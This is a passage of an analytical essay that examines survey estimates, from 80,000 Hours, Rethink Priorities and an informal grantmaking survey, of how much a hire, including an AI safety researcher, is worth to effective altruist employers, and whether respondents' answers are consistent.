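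The premium is also only a partial guide to how hard an employer should search. According to the reply that supplied the medians, respondents were comparing the two best people after an extensive evaluation. An employer that skipped the evaluation might hire its tenth-best applicant, and the loss could be much larger.

The same reply included a guess that even a slightly worse hire could easily take up more than 60 extra hours of managers' and colleagues' time a year. In an illustration by 80,000 Hours, a tenth of a manager's year costs $100,000, or about $500 an hour. At that rate, which is probably high, 60 hours a year would cost $90,000 over three years, almost exactly the average junior premium. A premium of this size is therefore possible even if the first choice is only slightly better than the second.

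### A price for how long?

Rethink Priorities gave no time period for either of its questions about a hiring round, whereas 80,000 Hours specified three years in 2017 and 2018. Respondents might have imagined a year, the usual length of a job at their organisation, or the time until they could hire again. Donors think in yearly amounts, so the meaning of the runner-up premium depends heavily on which period respondents had in mind.

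| Runner-up premium per year | If the answer covers 1 year | If it covers 2 years | If it covers 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, median | $50,000 | $25,000 | $16,667 |
| Junior, mean | $88,737 | $44,369 | $29,579 |
| Senior, median | $225,000 | $112,500 | $75,000 |
| Senior, mean | $455,278 | $227,639 | $151,759 |

Jeff, the Google engineer in 80,000 Hours' example, gave $125,000 a year. That is more than any of the junior figures, but the only senior figure it exceeds is the median when spread over two or three years. If Jeff were the first choice for a junior post, the premium alone would not justify giving up his donations to that employer.

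Whether Jeff should take the post could still depend on the runner-up's next job. Assuming the employer was thinking of the junior mean over one year, Jeff should take the post if the runner-up would do more than about $36,000 worth of good elsewhere. With the median spread over three years, the runner-up would have to do more than $108,000 worth of good a year. An employer answering the 2024 question has no reason to know whether that is likely.

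### Why the prices are lower than in 2018

The two employer prices look very low beside the earlier ones. In 2018 the mean price for losing a junior employee was $1.05 million, compared with $272,222 for a junior vacancy in 2024 and $88,737 for taking the runner-up. Rethink Priorities warned against a direct comparison and listed four differences in what the 2018 respondents had to imagine:

- They were losing an existing employee. That person had already passed selection and learned the job, while a new hire may turn out badly.
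- The loss lasted three years. In 2024 each respondent had to supply a period, and many may have chosen a shorter one.
- The employee could not work for anyone else in that time. In 2024 the rejected first choice remained free to do good work elsewhere, which an employer who cared about the whole field could count as a consolation.
- The price did not allow for the employee's replaceability. In 2024 the runner-up question supplied a replacement. (This difference may be smaller than it looks, since 80,000 Hours' operations review said that leaders had allowed for replacements in 2017.)

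The vacancy price is the fairer comparison because, like the 2018 figures, it doesn't allow for a replacement. The 2018 means were 3.9 times the 2024 vacancy price for junior staff and 5.1 times for senior staff. The research charity illustrates how much of this gap the wording might explain. Leaving its post empty for one year would cost it $150,000, and losing its trained researcher for three years with no replacement would cost $720,000. The second figure is 4.8 times the first, although the charity's opinion of its staff is the same in both cases.

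If the charity had a three-year vacancy in mind, however, its price would have been $450,000 and the ratio only 1.6. Employers may therefore really value staff less than before, but nobody can separate such a fall from the effects of the changes in wording and respondents. The 2018 respondents included people from OpenAI and other research organisations.

### The value to the community

Rethink Priorities described the recruit prices as more in line with previous responses, and the figures for senior staff are almost the same, at $7.3 million in 2024 and $7.4 million in 2018. But the 2024 respondents were valuing the rest of a person's career, while the 2018 respondents were valuing three years of work, so the similar figures don't show that the value placed on a senior hire has held steady.

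Rethink Priorities noted that a lifetime might reasonably be worth more than three years, but need not be. Respondents might discount later benefits, or expect a recruit to leave the community, change their values or be out of work.

Respondents put the recruit price above the vacancy price by an average of $1,775,000 for juniors and $5,991,667 for seniors. The median ratio of the first price to the second was about 5 at both levels. Rethink Priorities took this to mean that employers expect a typical hire to do about five times as much good for the wider community over a lifetime as for the employer. Moss suggested that respondents might have been thinking of the person's later jobs, greater productivity with experience, or good done outside work.

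Rethink Priorities concluded that a recruitment project would seem to justify an annual budget of $2 million if it brought in one extra person a year as good as a typical junior hire, or $200,000 if it had a 10% chance of doing so. It added in a footnote that this doesn't necessarily follow, because of risk and because the project's resources might do more good elsewhere.

There are two further reasons to treat these budgets as ceilings. A funder that pays $2 million for a recruit worth $2 million only breaks even. The $2 million figure is also a mean, so a project that finds recruits whom a typical employer would value should get less.

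Going by the medians, senior staff were worth four to five times as much as junior staff, whichever question Rethink Priorities asked. It thought the gap in salaries was probably smaller than that at many of these organisations. If so, employers get more from a senior hire for each dollar of pay. That could be a reason to offer experienced people more, but only if higher pay would attract better candidates.

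### Thirty minutes

Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey. Its roughly fifteen sets of questions covered the value of a hire, skills, causes, spending, AI safety, outreach and the growth of the movement. An attendee who spent equal time on each set had about two minutes to give all six dollar figures.

Two respondents confirmed this problem in the comments on the results. Jessica McCurdy said that she and many others had found the survey very hard and rather rushed, though she still thought it "directionally very informative". Patrick Gruban had felt underprepared. He was especially cautious about the prices because he had seen little discussion of such estimates and found it hard to come up with numbers in minutes. He acknowledged that the organisers might have struggled to get the same people to answer under better conditions.

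Rethink Priorities had received similar feedback and reported alongside the results that respondents had found the questions about hires particularly difficult to understand, and that some answers might reflect confusion or error. Some answers elsewhere in the survey also seem hasty. One respondent chose 4 billion as the ideal number of extra people to visit the movement's main websites in 2025, which is about half of humanity. Rethink Priorities could not rule out that others had mistaken the all-time number of visitors in the question for a yearly one.

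Moss thought the difficulty came mostly from what the organisers wanted to know, and less from the wording. He also guessed that if the prices were misleadingly high, social desirability was a more likely cause than confusion. One commenter would have trusted the answers more if the organisers had measured the same quantity in several ways and checked that the results agreed. Moss liked the idea but replied that it would lengthen a survey people already found too long.

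He thought a small working group was more promising, though it would take a lot of time. The group would study the questions at length and present its findings to the forum, whose members would then give their own answers. Gruban said he would have preferred working groups for the prices in particular.

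## What a new AI safety worker is said to be worth

In the 2024 survey, respondents estimated the value of a typical hire at their own organisation, whatever problem it worked on. There are fewer estimates for AI safety workers specifically. The most complete set is from 2018, when 80,000 Hours asked the leaders it surveyed to put a dollar value on five hypothetical recruits, three of whom would work on AI.

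### Five hypothetical recruits

80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay that day to "immediately add someone to the community" with a particular ability. One recruit could get a job in technical safety research (how to make AI systems themselves safe) at OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Another could join a strategy research team (how companies and governments should handle advanced AI) at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute. The third AI recruit could get an AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government.

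The other two recruits allow a comparison. One could do policy research on catastrophic biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The other was a capable person who worried about catastrophic risks, spoke Chinese well, and was about to start a master's in public policy in China.

| Recruit | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technical safety researcher | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |
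| US government security staffer working on AI | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| China specialist | $70,000 | $1.0 million | $2.13 million | $5.9 million |
| Health security researcher | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6 million | $3.8 million |

The label for the government staffer is an inference, because that row has no label in the published table, but it is very likely correct. The other four rows follow the order of the question, and the staffer is the only option left for the unlabelled row. Below the table, 80,000 Hours linked to its career profiles in the same order, and the links at that point are about AI policy.

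The median value of a technical researcher was 75% higher than that of a strategy researcher, but the strategy researcher had the higher mean. The government staffer's mean is nearly five times the median because a few respondents gave very high values. The 18 answers for that role total about $213 million, and the lowest nine make up at most $22.5 million of that. The technical researcher's mean is only about a third above the median, so the choice of average matters much less. The answers still varied widely, with the 90th percentile 23 times the 10th.

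The question described the recruits' abilities but not whether they would take the job or how long they would stay. It was also about adding a whole extra person to the community, so if the recruit took a place at DeepMind that someone else would have filled, that other person would still be available to do something useful. Like any recruit price, the answers are therefore more useful to a funder than to someone with an offer from DeepMind.

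### Whose estimate, and whose money?

Most of the people who gave these figures would not have been hiring the recruit. 80,000 Hours added the question partly because some of the relevant organisations couldn't answer for themselves. Its 37 respondents included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two from the Future of Humanity Institute. 18 respondents answered this question, and 80,000 Hours did not identify them. So at least 15 of them must have been valuing a technical researcher for another organisation, and at least 14 a strategy researcher.

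Outsiders have less reason to overrate an organization's staff, and they may find it easier to think about the whole field. But they are less likely to know how much the last few researchers DeepMind hired contributed, or how hard they were to find.

The money also belonged to Open Philanthropy, so respondents had to guess how it would otherwise be spent. 80,000 Hours thought some might have imagined Open Philanthropy cutting that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future by the same amount, while others might have thought of its "last dollar", which could be a grant for global health thirty years later.

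Going by the survey's medians, leaders thought a donation to a fund for the long-term future did about 33 times as much good as one to a fund for global development. Suppose two respondents agree that a researcher would do as much good as $100,000 of long-term grants. If one imagines Open Philanthropy cutting those grants and the other imagines it cutting global development grants, the first should answer $100,000 and the second about $3.3 million. Disagreement about which grants would be cut could therefore produce the whole 23-fold spread in the prices for a technical researcher, even if everyone agreed on how much good the researcher would do.

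It also makes these prices hard to compare with the retention prices from the same survey. 80,000 Hours expected the recruit prices to be higher because they covered a person who would otherwise never have joined, not just three years of work. But the median recruit price for a technical researcher was below the $3 million median for losing a senior employee for three years.

Impatience could explain some of this. In another question, the median respondent was indifferent between one good hire now and two equally good hires two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, a whole steady career is worth only about one and a half times its first three years. However, 80,000 Hours put little weight on the 41%, and some respondents had misunderstood the question. The two prices also refer to different money, since employers pricing a colleague were thinking of donations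 to their own organisation. Finally, the recruit price was the most a buyer should pay, while the retention price was the least an employer would accept.

### The price 80,000 Hours used for itself

80,000 Hours judged its work partly by the careers it had changed, so it needed its own estimate of what those changes were worth. In notes to its annual review for 2018, it explained that it sorted them into buckets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points. Someone who became an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI, in significant part because of its advice, would typically count for 100 points. It had originally meant 100 points to correspond very roughly to donating between $1 million and $10 million to the long-term future fund.

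This valuation at least specifies where the money goes. It also compares direct work with earning to give, since other career changes used the same scale:

| Points | AI safety | Earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading group | A realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | On track to earn about $200,000 a year |

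On this scale, an engineer who earned $250,000 a year and gave generously did about as much good as a student starting on the path to an AI safety job, and far less than a researcher who had completed it. But each bucket covers a wide range of values. The points also measured only the improvement over what the person would otherwise have done, adjusted for how likely the change was without 80,000 Hours, so a career could be worth more than its points.

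The median of $1.43 million for a strategy researcher falls inside the $1 million to $10 million range, but this only weakly confirms the range, because the same organisation designed the scale and the survey, and three of its staff were among the respondents. When someone went into AI safety research, 80,000 Hours would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess the person's potential. Those guesses would be closer to an insider's valuation, but the notes do not include them. 80,000 Hours saw many problems with converting points into dollars and wanted a better system.

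80,000 Hours has since given donors a lower figure for a broader group. On its donation page, it values an average career change at hundreds of thousands of dollars over a lifetime. That average covers every cause and includes decisions to go to graduate school as well as to take a particular job.

### A much lower price for a trainee

A survey from around 2024 produced a figure for technical researchers that was one-twentieth of the 2018 median. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger surveyed readers with experience in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and particularly sought people who had made grants in the field. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 responses, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

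The blogger worried that a dollar would mean different things to people who managed very different sums, so respondents measured everything in researchers. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like the one run by MATS Research, assumed to be a typical graduate rather than the last one admitted. One item they valued was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer was eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

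This is also about a sixteenth of the 2024 survey's mean recruit price for a junior hire. Part of the gap arises because the 2018 recruit could already get a job at one of three named employers, whereas a MATS graduate might never get such a job. If one graduate in five reached the 2018 standard and the rest contributed nothing, $125,000 per graduate would mean $625,000 for each one who did, which would still leave a fourfold gap.

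Differences in whose money was being counted could explain the rest. A dollar held by a good grantmaker who shares your values is worth more than a dollar Open Philanthropy might have spent on something you care less about, so it takes fewer such dollars to equal the value of a researcher. The period of work was also unclear. Some items specified one person working for one year, and a commenter asked whether the others meant an entire career.

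Commenters also questioned the comparisons with policy. The median respondent was indifferent between giving a grantmaker $8.1 million and moving US policy on AI up by five percentage points, on a scale from the worst possible policies to the best. One commenter thought this was far too low a value for improving the policies of a government that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. The blogger mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. If both points are right, respondents undervalued the grantmaker's money as well as the policy change, and $125,000 is too high a price for a researcher.

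A commenter who helped run MATS said that even $100,000, the blogger's rounded-down version of the $125,000, was four to five times what it cost to add one person to a cohort, which puts that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. Another commenter replied that the last person admitted would be worse than the typical graduate, and that others had already paid for much of the learning that gets people into MATS. The first commenter thought the difference in quality was small, because mentors choose their own students and rarely compete for the same ones. An extra place sometimes also brings in an extra mentor. The point about earlier learning is harder to dismiss, because the price was for a new researcher and MATS pays only for the last stage of producing one.

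The blogger recommended the results only as "a very rough starting point". Separating policy people from technical people, or giving more weight to experienced respondents, made little difference.

### What AI safety employers have said

Neither the 2018 prices nor the blogger's came from a survey specifically of AI safety employers. Such employers were a small minority in the general surveys of the movement's leaders. Of the 38 respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, two were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one was from AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. Of the 37 in 2018, one each came from those two groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which worked on AI alongside other dangers, brings the totals to seven in 2017 and eight in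 2018. 80,000 Hours published no breakdown by field, so the retention prices for AI safety can't be separated from the rest. Rethink Priorities did not list the organisations that took part in the 2024 forum.

Several groups have questioned people in AI safety, but none reported a dollar value for a hire. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed experts for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum. MATS Research held interviews for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) and another round in late 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

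| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priced a recruit** | | | |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | 18 leaders, mostly outside AI safety | What Open Philanthropy should pay for a recruit | Median of $2.5 million for a technical researcher |
| *Informal survey on AI grantmaking* | 50 blog readers with relevant experience | Researchers equal in value to $1 million | Median of $125,000 per researcher |
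| **Described or ranked needs** | | | |
| Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 19 of 54 experts approached | Which groups the field needs more of | Information security experts came first |
| MATS Research, 2024 | 31 interviews | Which types of researcher employers want | Mostly people who run experiments quickly |
| MATS Research, 2025 | 23 interviews | Skills gaps and limits on hiring | Too few senior people to supervise |
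| BlueDot Impact | More than 10 hiring managers | Hiring needs | People who can lead work independently |

Barnes's survey of 38 hiring managers belongs in the second group. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 further interviews, but 18 of those were with experienced professionals, many of whom were trying to enter the field.

No one seems to have surveyed AI safety employers separately on how much money would make up for losing a hire, taking the runner-up or leaving a post empty. Published answers therefore don't show whether these employers value their staff more highly than other effective altruist employers do, or whether the gap between their first and second choices is larger. The interviews suggest some reasons why the dollar values would vary.

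One factor in a hire's value is how much supervision is available. According to MATS Research, many talented junior researchers were entering the field in late 2025, but each senior researcher could guide only a few before quality suffered. Even organisations with money to spend looked for people who needed minimal supervision. Suppose a junior researcher adds $100,000 a year with a supervisor and nothing without one, and a senior researcher can supervise three. A new senior researcher then makes $300,000 of junior work possible each year, on top of their own research, while another junior researcher adds nothing until a supervisor is free. An employer in this position could reasonably put a very high value on a senior hire and almost none on a junior one.

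BlueDot Impact also heard from its hiring managers that they need people who can work independently. BlueDot has an interest in this advice, since it goes on to recommend its own course as a way into the field, but MATS and Barnes reported the same need.

A single price for "an AI safety researcher" also covers people whom the same employer would value very differently. In 2024, MATS Research distinguished Connectors, who develop new research ideas, from Iterators, who quickly run experiments, and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Small organisations had mostly formed around one Connector's ideas and had little use for another Connector. As they approached about 20 staff, they began to need Amplifiers badly. The safety teams at large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators most. Most employers might therefore place little value on a brilliant Connector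 whose work would be worth a great deal to the field.

The 2018 recruits did not include some of the people now in demand. There were no managers or operations staff, whom 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes as neglected, and no information security experts, whom Justen and colleagues found to be most in demand in 2023.

AI may change what a recruit is worth over a career. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. The value of a whole career would then depend less on how fast a recruit can run experiments now than on whether they can grow into a different job. MATS had found no consistent pattern in its interviewees' predictions in 2024, and it had not formally checked how well its report from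 that year held up.

### When money is the shortage

Benjamin Todd thought in 2020 that AI safety research was short of skilled people, not money. In his conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he said that DeepMind, OpenAI and even some nonprofits had spare funds, and that anyone good enough could usually get a job. Money could not quickly produce more such people, because good safety research requires caring about the problem as well as technical skill. He also thought that one more motivated person often led to more progress than another $100,000 across the problems 80,000 Hours focused on. Such a person could find a salary in government or a university even if the movement could not fund them.

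This claim is about the field as a whole, and employers within it differ. A donation would make almost no difference to a company like Google DeepMind, so a price expressed in donations could be enormous and still be a poor measure of the hire's value. MATS Research found that some large organisations had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount, which a donation would not lift. By contrast, it found in 2024 that organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funding.

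Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how low a reasonable price could be. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported a strong pool of candidates in the current hiring round and warned that a lack of money might force Forethought to hire fewer researchers than it thought best. It needed $2.4 million to maintain its existing budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. Fundraising appeals tend to stress the need for money, but if Forethought was right about its candidates, it should have accepted roughly the cost of employing another good researcher as compensation for losing one, since it could have used the money to hire someone it would otherwise have had to turn away.

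## Do the answers fit together?

Nobody can look up the true value of a hire, but some of the respondents' other answers limit what dollar values they can sensibly give. For example, an employer who reports plenty of good applicants and a desperate need for money shouldn't also want millions of dollars to compensate for losing one member of staff.

### Short of people or short of money

In 2017 and 2018, respondents rated how far a lack of talent held back their organisation, and how far a lack of funding did, on separate scales from 0 to 4. 80,000 Hours published both years side by side:

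| | Funding, 2017 | Funding, 2018 | Talent, 2017 | Talent, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 90th percentile | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The ratings are consistent with the prices, as 80,000 Hours noted. Employers who are shorter of people than of money should want more than a salary's worth of donations to make up for losing someone. But the ratings would be just as consistent with a price of $200,000 as with one of $3 million.

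The change between the two years fits less well. The median funding rating rose from 1 to 2. If money had become scarcer, employers should have accepted fewer dollars for losing someone, yet the median price for a senior hire tripled. The mean talent rating did rise by 0.2, which pushes the other way, but that seems a small change to set against a tripling. (Medians of whole-number ratings jump easily, so this is only weak evidence that the tripling was not real.)

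In an earlier version of the question, in 2016, employers rated themselves on a single scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding) and averaged 2.1. They also reported that their management teams spent 10% of their time on hiring and 9% on fundraising. 80,000 Hours asked why employers who were mainly short of people would divide their time so evenly. It suggested that the right candidates might not exist, that employers might be neglecting hiring, or that they might spend a lot of uncounted time retaining staff. If the right candidates didn't exist, the answers wouldn't conflict, because an employer can badly need staff and still gain nothing from more searching.

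Many respondents in 2018 said that neither shortage was severe. 80,000 Hours thought these respondents' organisations might already be the right size, or might be short of something else, such as management capacity. A shortage of managers would raise the value of trained staff more than that of new recruits.

### What doubling the budget would do

The most useful check comes from two questions that 80,000 Hours asked in 2017. It asked respondents how much more good their organisation would do over the next three years, compared with no change, if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled instead. Eighteen people answered.

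| Extra good | Double the funding | Double the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4% | 22% |
| Median | 28% | 40% |
| Mean | 36% | 48% |
| 90th percentile | 71% | 86% |

80,000 Hours took these answers as evidence that employers were shorter of talent than of money. But the mean answer for doubling the applicants was only about a third higher than for doubling the budget, which looks far too small a difference to be consistent with valuing a hire in the millions of dollars.

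But doubling the funding of an organisation that spends $1 million a year costs $3 million over three years. By the median answer, that would let it do 28% more good. If every extra dollar does the same amount of good, $1 million buys a little over 9%. The median price for losing a senior hire in 2017 was also $1 million, so the two answers fit together if a senior person accounts for about 9% of what the organisation achieves. The junior median of $250,000 corresponds to a little over 2%. Neither share would be surprising for an organisation with perhaps ten staff.

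In a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), Todd modelled an organisation of the same size, which spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. A hire who adds $1 million of value raises its impact by 10%, and he concluded that such a person could do more good in the job than by earning to give. The doubling answers suggest a lower threshold for matching the hire through donations. If a second million dollars would produce 28% more good, or $2.8 million of value, a donor could match this hire by giving about $357,000 a year, or $1.07 million over three years. That is again very close to the median price for a senior hire, but the match is partly luck, since Todd offered his figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

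Alex Gordon-Brown objected that Todd's $1 million ignored what senior staff would otherwise have done with the time the hire took up. In his example, that time could have produced $950,000 of value elsewhere, so the hire added only $50,000. By the same arithmetic, a donation of about $18,000 a year would match it. Todd agreed that the staff time hiring takes counts against these jobs, but he expected that employers had allowed for at least some of it in their figures, and Gordon-Brown was sceptical of this.

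The highest prices are harder to justify. If each doubling of the budget adds 28%, an organisation that spends $1 million a year and would want $10 million to make up for losing one person must think that person accounts for roughly half of its work. That might be true of a founder. At an organisation that spends $10 million a year, the person would need to account for only about 9% of the work to justify the same price.

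Some respondents thought that doubling their funding would add 4% or less to their organisation's work. If such an organisation spent $1 million a year, a person who contributed 4% of its work would be worth at least $3 million.

So the funding answers are compatible with prices in the millions. The answers about applicants fit less well, because they look too high. For the $1 million organisation, 40% more good is worth at least $4.3 million in donations. If it makes six hires in three years, the larger pool is worth about $700,000 per hire. Half the time, the best candidate in a doubled pool would have been in the original pool, so the newcomers who are hired would have to be worth $1.4 million more than the old first choice on average. That is more than the median price for losing a senior hire altogether. Perhaps respondents imagined making more hires as well as better ones. 80,000 Hours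 warned that people might have understood the doubling of the pool quite differently.

### How fast a hire loses value

80,000 Hours also asked how much it mattered when money and people arrived. In 2018 it asked how large a donation in three years would be worth as much as $100,000 today. The median answer implied a discount rate of 16% a year, and six respondents gave rates above 50%. 80,000 Hours had very low confidence in these results. For example, an organisation about to run out of money could reasonably give a very high rate that the wider community would have no reason to share.

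The precise-looking percentages probably came from round dollar amounts. In 2017, five of the 17 published rates were 14%, which is the annual rate implied by asking for $150,000 in three years instead of $100,000 now. Two were 26%, which corresponds to $200,000, and one was 44%, which corresponds to $300,000.

For hires, 80,000 Hours asked respondents to imagine their last good hire, or one at an organisation they knew. They could have that person when they did, or two people of the same ability X years later. The second person did not have to work for them. If someone is indifferent, one hire now is worth two hires after X years, so the yearly discount rate r satisfies

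(1 + r)^X = 2

The median answer was two years, which gives an annual rate of 41%, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Three people answered six months, which means value doubles twice in a year, a rate of 300%. 80,000 Hours called this "mind-boggling" but offered possible justifications. For instance, a project might fail if it doesn't get the right person immediately, or an early hire might recruit and manage others.

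It also acknowledged that some respondents had misread the question. A few gave the second hire little weight because their organisation had no use for a duplicate of the first. If the median respondent counted the second hire as half a hire, a two-year delay was worth one and a half hires rather than two, and the implied annual discount rate falls from 41% to 22%.

At the median discount rate for hires, 41%, a person who arrives next year is worth 71% as much as one who arrives today. At the median rate for money, 16%, next year's dollar is worth 86% of today's. Together, these rates imply that the dollar value of a hire should fall by about 18% over the next year. Respondents may have expected good people to become easier to find, but the median dollar values rose between 2017 and 2018.

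### From three years to a whole career

The discount rate can also be used to compare the price of losing someone for three years with the price of a new recruit. 80,000 Hours did not publish this calculation. It assumes that the employee's career starts three years late but is otherwise the same, that nobody fills the gap, that the 41% discount rate applies throughout, and that a single respondent gave the median answer to every question.

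At a discount rate of 41% a year, a hire's value falls after three years to 1/1.41³, or 36%, of the original, a loss of 64%. If that loss is worth $3 million, the 2018 median for a senior hire, the hire's full value is $3 million ÷ 0.64, or about $4.7 million. By the same calculation, the junior median of $450,000 implies a full value of about $700,000.

The median prices for the five hypothetical recruits that year ran from $950,000 to $2.5 million, all between the two earlier figures. This is reasonable, since someone able to get a research job at DeepMind is probably worth more than a typical events organiser and less than a typical director of research.

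But this agreement depends on the 41%. At 22%, a late start reduces a person's value by only 45%, and the implied totals rise to $6.6 million for a senior hire and just under $1 million for a junior one. The typical junior hire would then be worth slightly more than a researcher on catastrophic biological risks at Johns Hopkins.

Three years of a person's work can't be worth more than all of it, so no discount rate can bring the senior figure below $3 million. If a technical safety researcher is at least as valuable as a senior hire, discounting therefore can't explain the researcher's median of $2.5 million.

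One explanation is that the answers refer to different kinds of dollars. At the 2017 forum, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good a well-informed donor could do with a $1 billion lottery prize than with $100 million. The median guess was 4.5 times, which makes each dollar of the additional $900 million about 39% as useful as a dollar of the first $100 million. The median employer thought that if its own budget just doubled, the added dollars would be 28% as useful as its existing ones. Money that a donor could spread across the movement seems to have kept its value better than money tied to one employer, so it would take fewer Open Philanthropy dollars than employer dollars to match the value of the same person.

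### How many jobs make a career?

Vasco Grilo publicly made a similar check of the 2024 prices when commenting on the results from Rethink Priorities. He divided the price of a new recruit by the premium for hiring the first choice over the runner-up. By this measure, a recruit was worth about 40 junior hires, using the junior premium published at the time, or 16 senior hires. Grilo assumed that a junior job lasts three years and a senior job ten, so the recruits would need careers of 121 and 161 years, respectively.

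The later junior premium of $88,737 reduces the 40 jobs to 23, which would still take 69 years. The senior result doesn't change.

Moss replied that Grilo had used the wrong divisor. Dividing by the cost of an empty post instead gives the median ratio of about 5, which Moss thought was closer to the number of further jobs a typical hire might take. On Grilo's assumptions, five jobs would take a junior recruit 15 years and a senior one 50, which is still a very long time to spend in senior posts.

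Grilo answered that, except for a few senior roles, an employer who misses out on a candidate usually hires someone less qualified. He therefore thought respondents were overestimating the value of a larger talent pool relative to more funding.

The dispute depends on what happens to the runner-up. Gordon-Brown had worked through this in a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018). Suppose candidate A would add $500,000 a year to an organisation and candidate B $400,000. The organisation should give up no more than $100,000 a year to have A apply. But if hiring A frees B to do something almost as valuable elsewhere, the world gains nearly $500,000 a year. The community can therefore value A much more highly than the employer does without contradiction.

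Gordon-Brown had come to doubt that B usually finds such work. He thought it more than 50% likely that B would be unemployed for a significant period, or would keep an existing job and donate much less than the sums employers talked about. In that case, adding A to the pool is worth little more than the difference between A and B, which is the quantity Grilo divides by.

Using the 2024 averages, the number of typical hires that a recruit is worth depends on the runner-up as follows:

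| What the runner-up does elsewhere | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 23 | 16 |
| Half as much good as in the lost job | 11 | 8 |
| As much good as in the lost job | 7.5 | 5 |

In the middle case, 11 junior jobs of three years each would take about 34 years, which is a normal career, but eight senior jobs of ten years each would still be too many for one career. However, the ten-year figure is Grilo's, and the survey didn't give employers a period. If they were thinking of one year's work, even the top row describes careers of 23 and 16 years. Grilo's test shows that the runner-up premium and long jobs can't together explain the recruit prices, but it can't establish that respondents made a mistake.

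Employers at the forum also said how large a one-year grant they could use before the cost-effectiveness of their marginal spending fell by more than half. The median was $5 million, far more than the average price they put on leaving even a senior post empty. The typical employer still had good uses for a sum as large as the price it named, so a lack of things to spend money on can't be the main reason for that price.

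The other answer fits badly. Rethink Priorities asked how many people would have to hear about effective altruism in some depth, such as through a long article, to match the value of 1,000 new highly engaged members. Respondents were told to assume that none of these people would become highly engaged themselves. The median answer was a million. Rethink Priorities reports this as 10,000 readers per member, although a million divided by 1,000 is 1,000. Suppose a highly engaged member is worth only a tenth of the average price of a junior recruit, or about $200,000. An article with 100,000 readers would then be worth $2 million at 10,000 readers per member, or $20 million at 1,000, even if it produced no highly engaged members. Probably few people at the forum would advise a funder to pay that. Either the recruit price or the value of a reader is probably much too high.

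### Averages can clash when people don't

Most of these checks compare the average answer to one question with the average answer to another, and different people may have answered each question. Suppose five employers would want $500,000, $1 million, $3 million, $5 million and $10 million to make up for losing someone for three years, and each thinks a whole career is worth 1.5 times as much. The median for three years is $3 million. If only the first three employers answer the question about a whole career, the median for that question is $1.5 million. A whole career then seems to be worth half as much as three years of it, even though all five employers are consistent.

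Something like this could have happened in 2018, when 27 people put a dollar value on losing a senior hire and only 18 put one on the recruits. Outsiders can't check because 80,000 Hours did not release individual answers, though it could have compared each person's answers privately and published the result. Rethink Priorities did this in 2024 by calculating ratios for each respondent and then taking the median. Moss's ratio of 5 is therefore better evidence of what individuals thought than Grilo's 40 or 16.

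Some respondents certainly misunderstood the questions. In 2017 some gave 1/x instead of x, and someone who means 10 but writes 1/10 is out by a factor of a hundred. A dollar price based on the wrong scenario is harder to spot than an upside-down ratio, because it looks like any other dollar price. 80,000 Hours also found in 2018 that some people had counted only the benefits of a larger hiring pool to their own organisation, when it had meant to ask about the benefits to the world.

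Consistent answers would not necessarily be right either. 80,000 Hours thought respondents could easily forget that losing an employee frees up a manager's time. Someone who forgot this in every answer could pass all these checks and still overvalue every hire. The same problem weakens Moss's 2024 point that surveys had asked about the value of hires in several ways over the years and kept getting very high answers. If employers like to think well of their staff, they will do so however the question is worded.

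The commenter who wanted consistency checks in the 2024 survey had a better test in mind. In separate parts of the survey, respondents would compare the value of donations to animal welfare and global health, to global health and AI, and to animal welfare and AI. The first two answers determine what the third should be. One more question would have allowed the same kind of test for hires. Rethink Priorities calculated the value of the second choice by subtracting the runner-up premium from the price of an empty post. It could also have asked employers directly how much they would want for leaving the post empty when only the second choice was available, then checked which employers' answers were consistent.

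## What employers did: hiring pace, pay and rejected applicants

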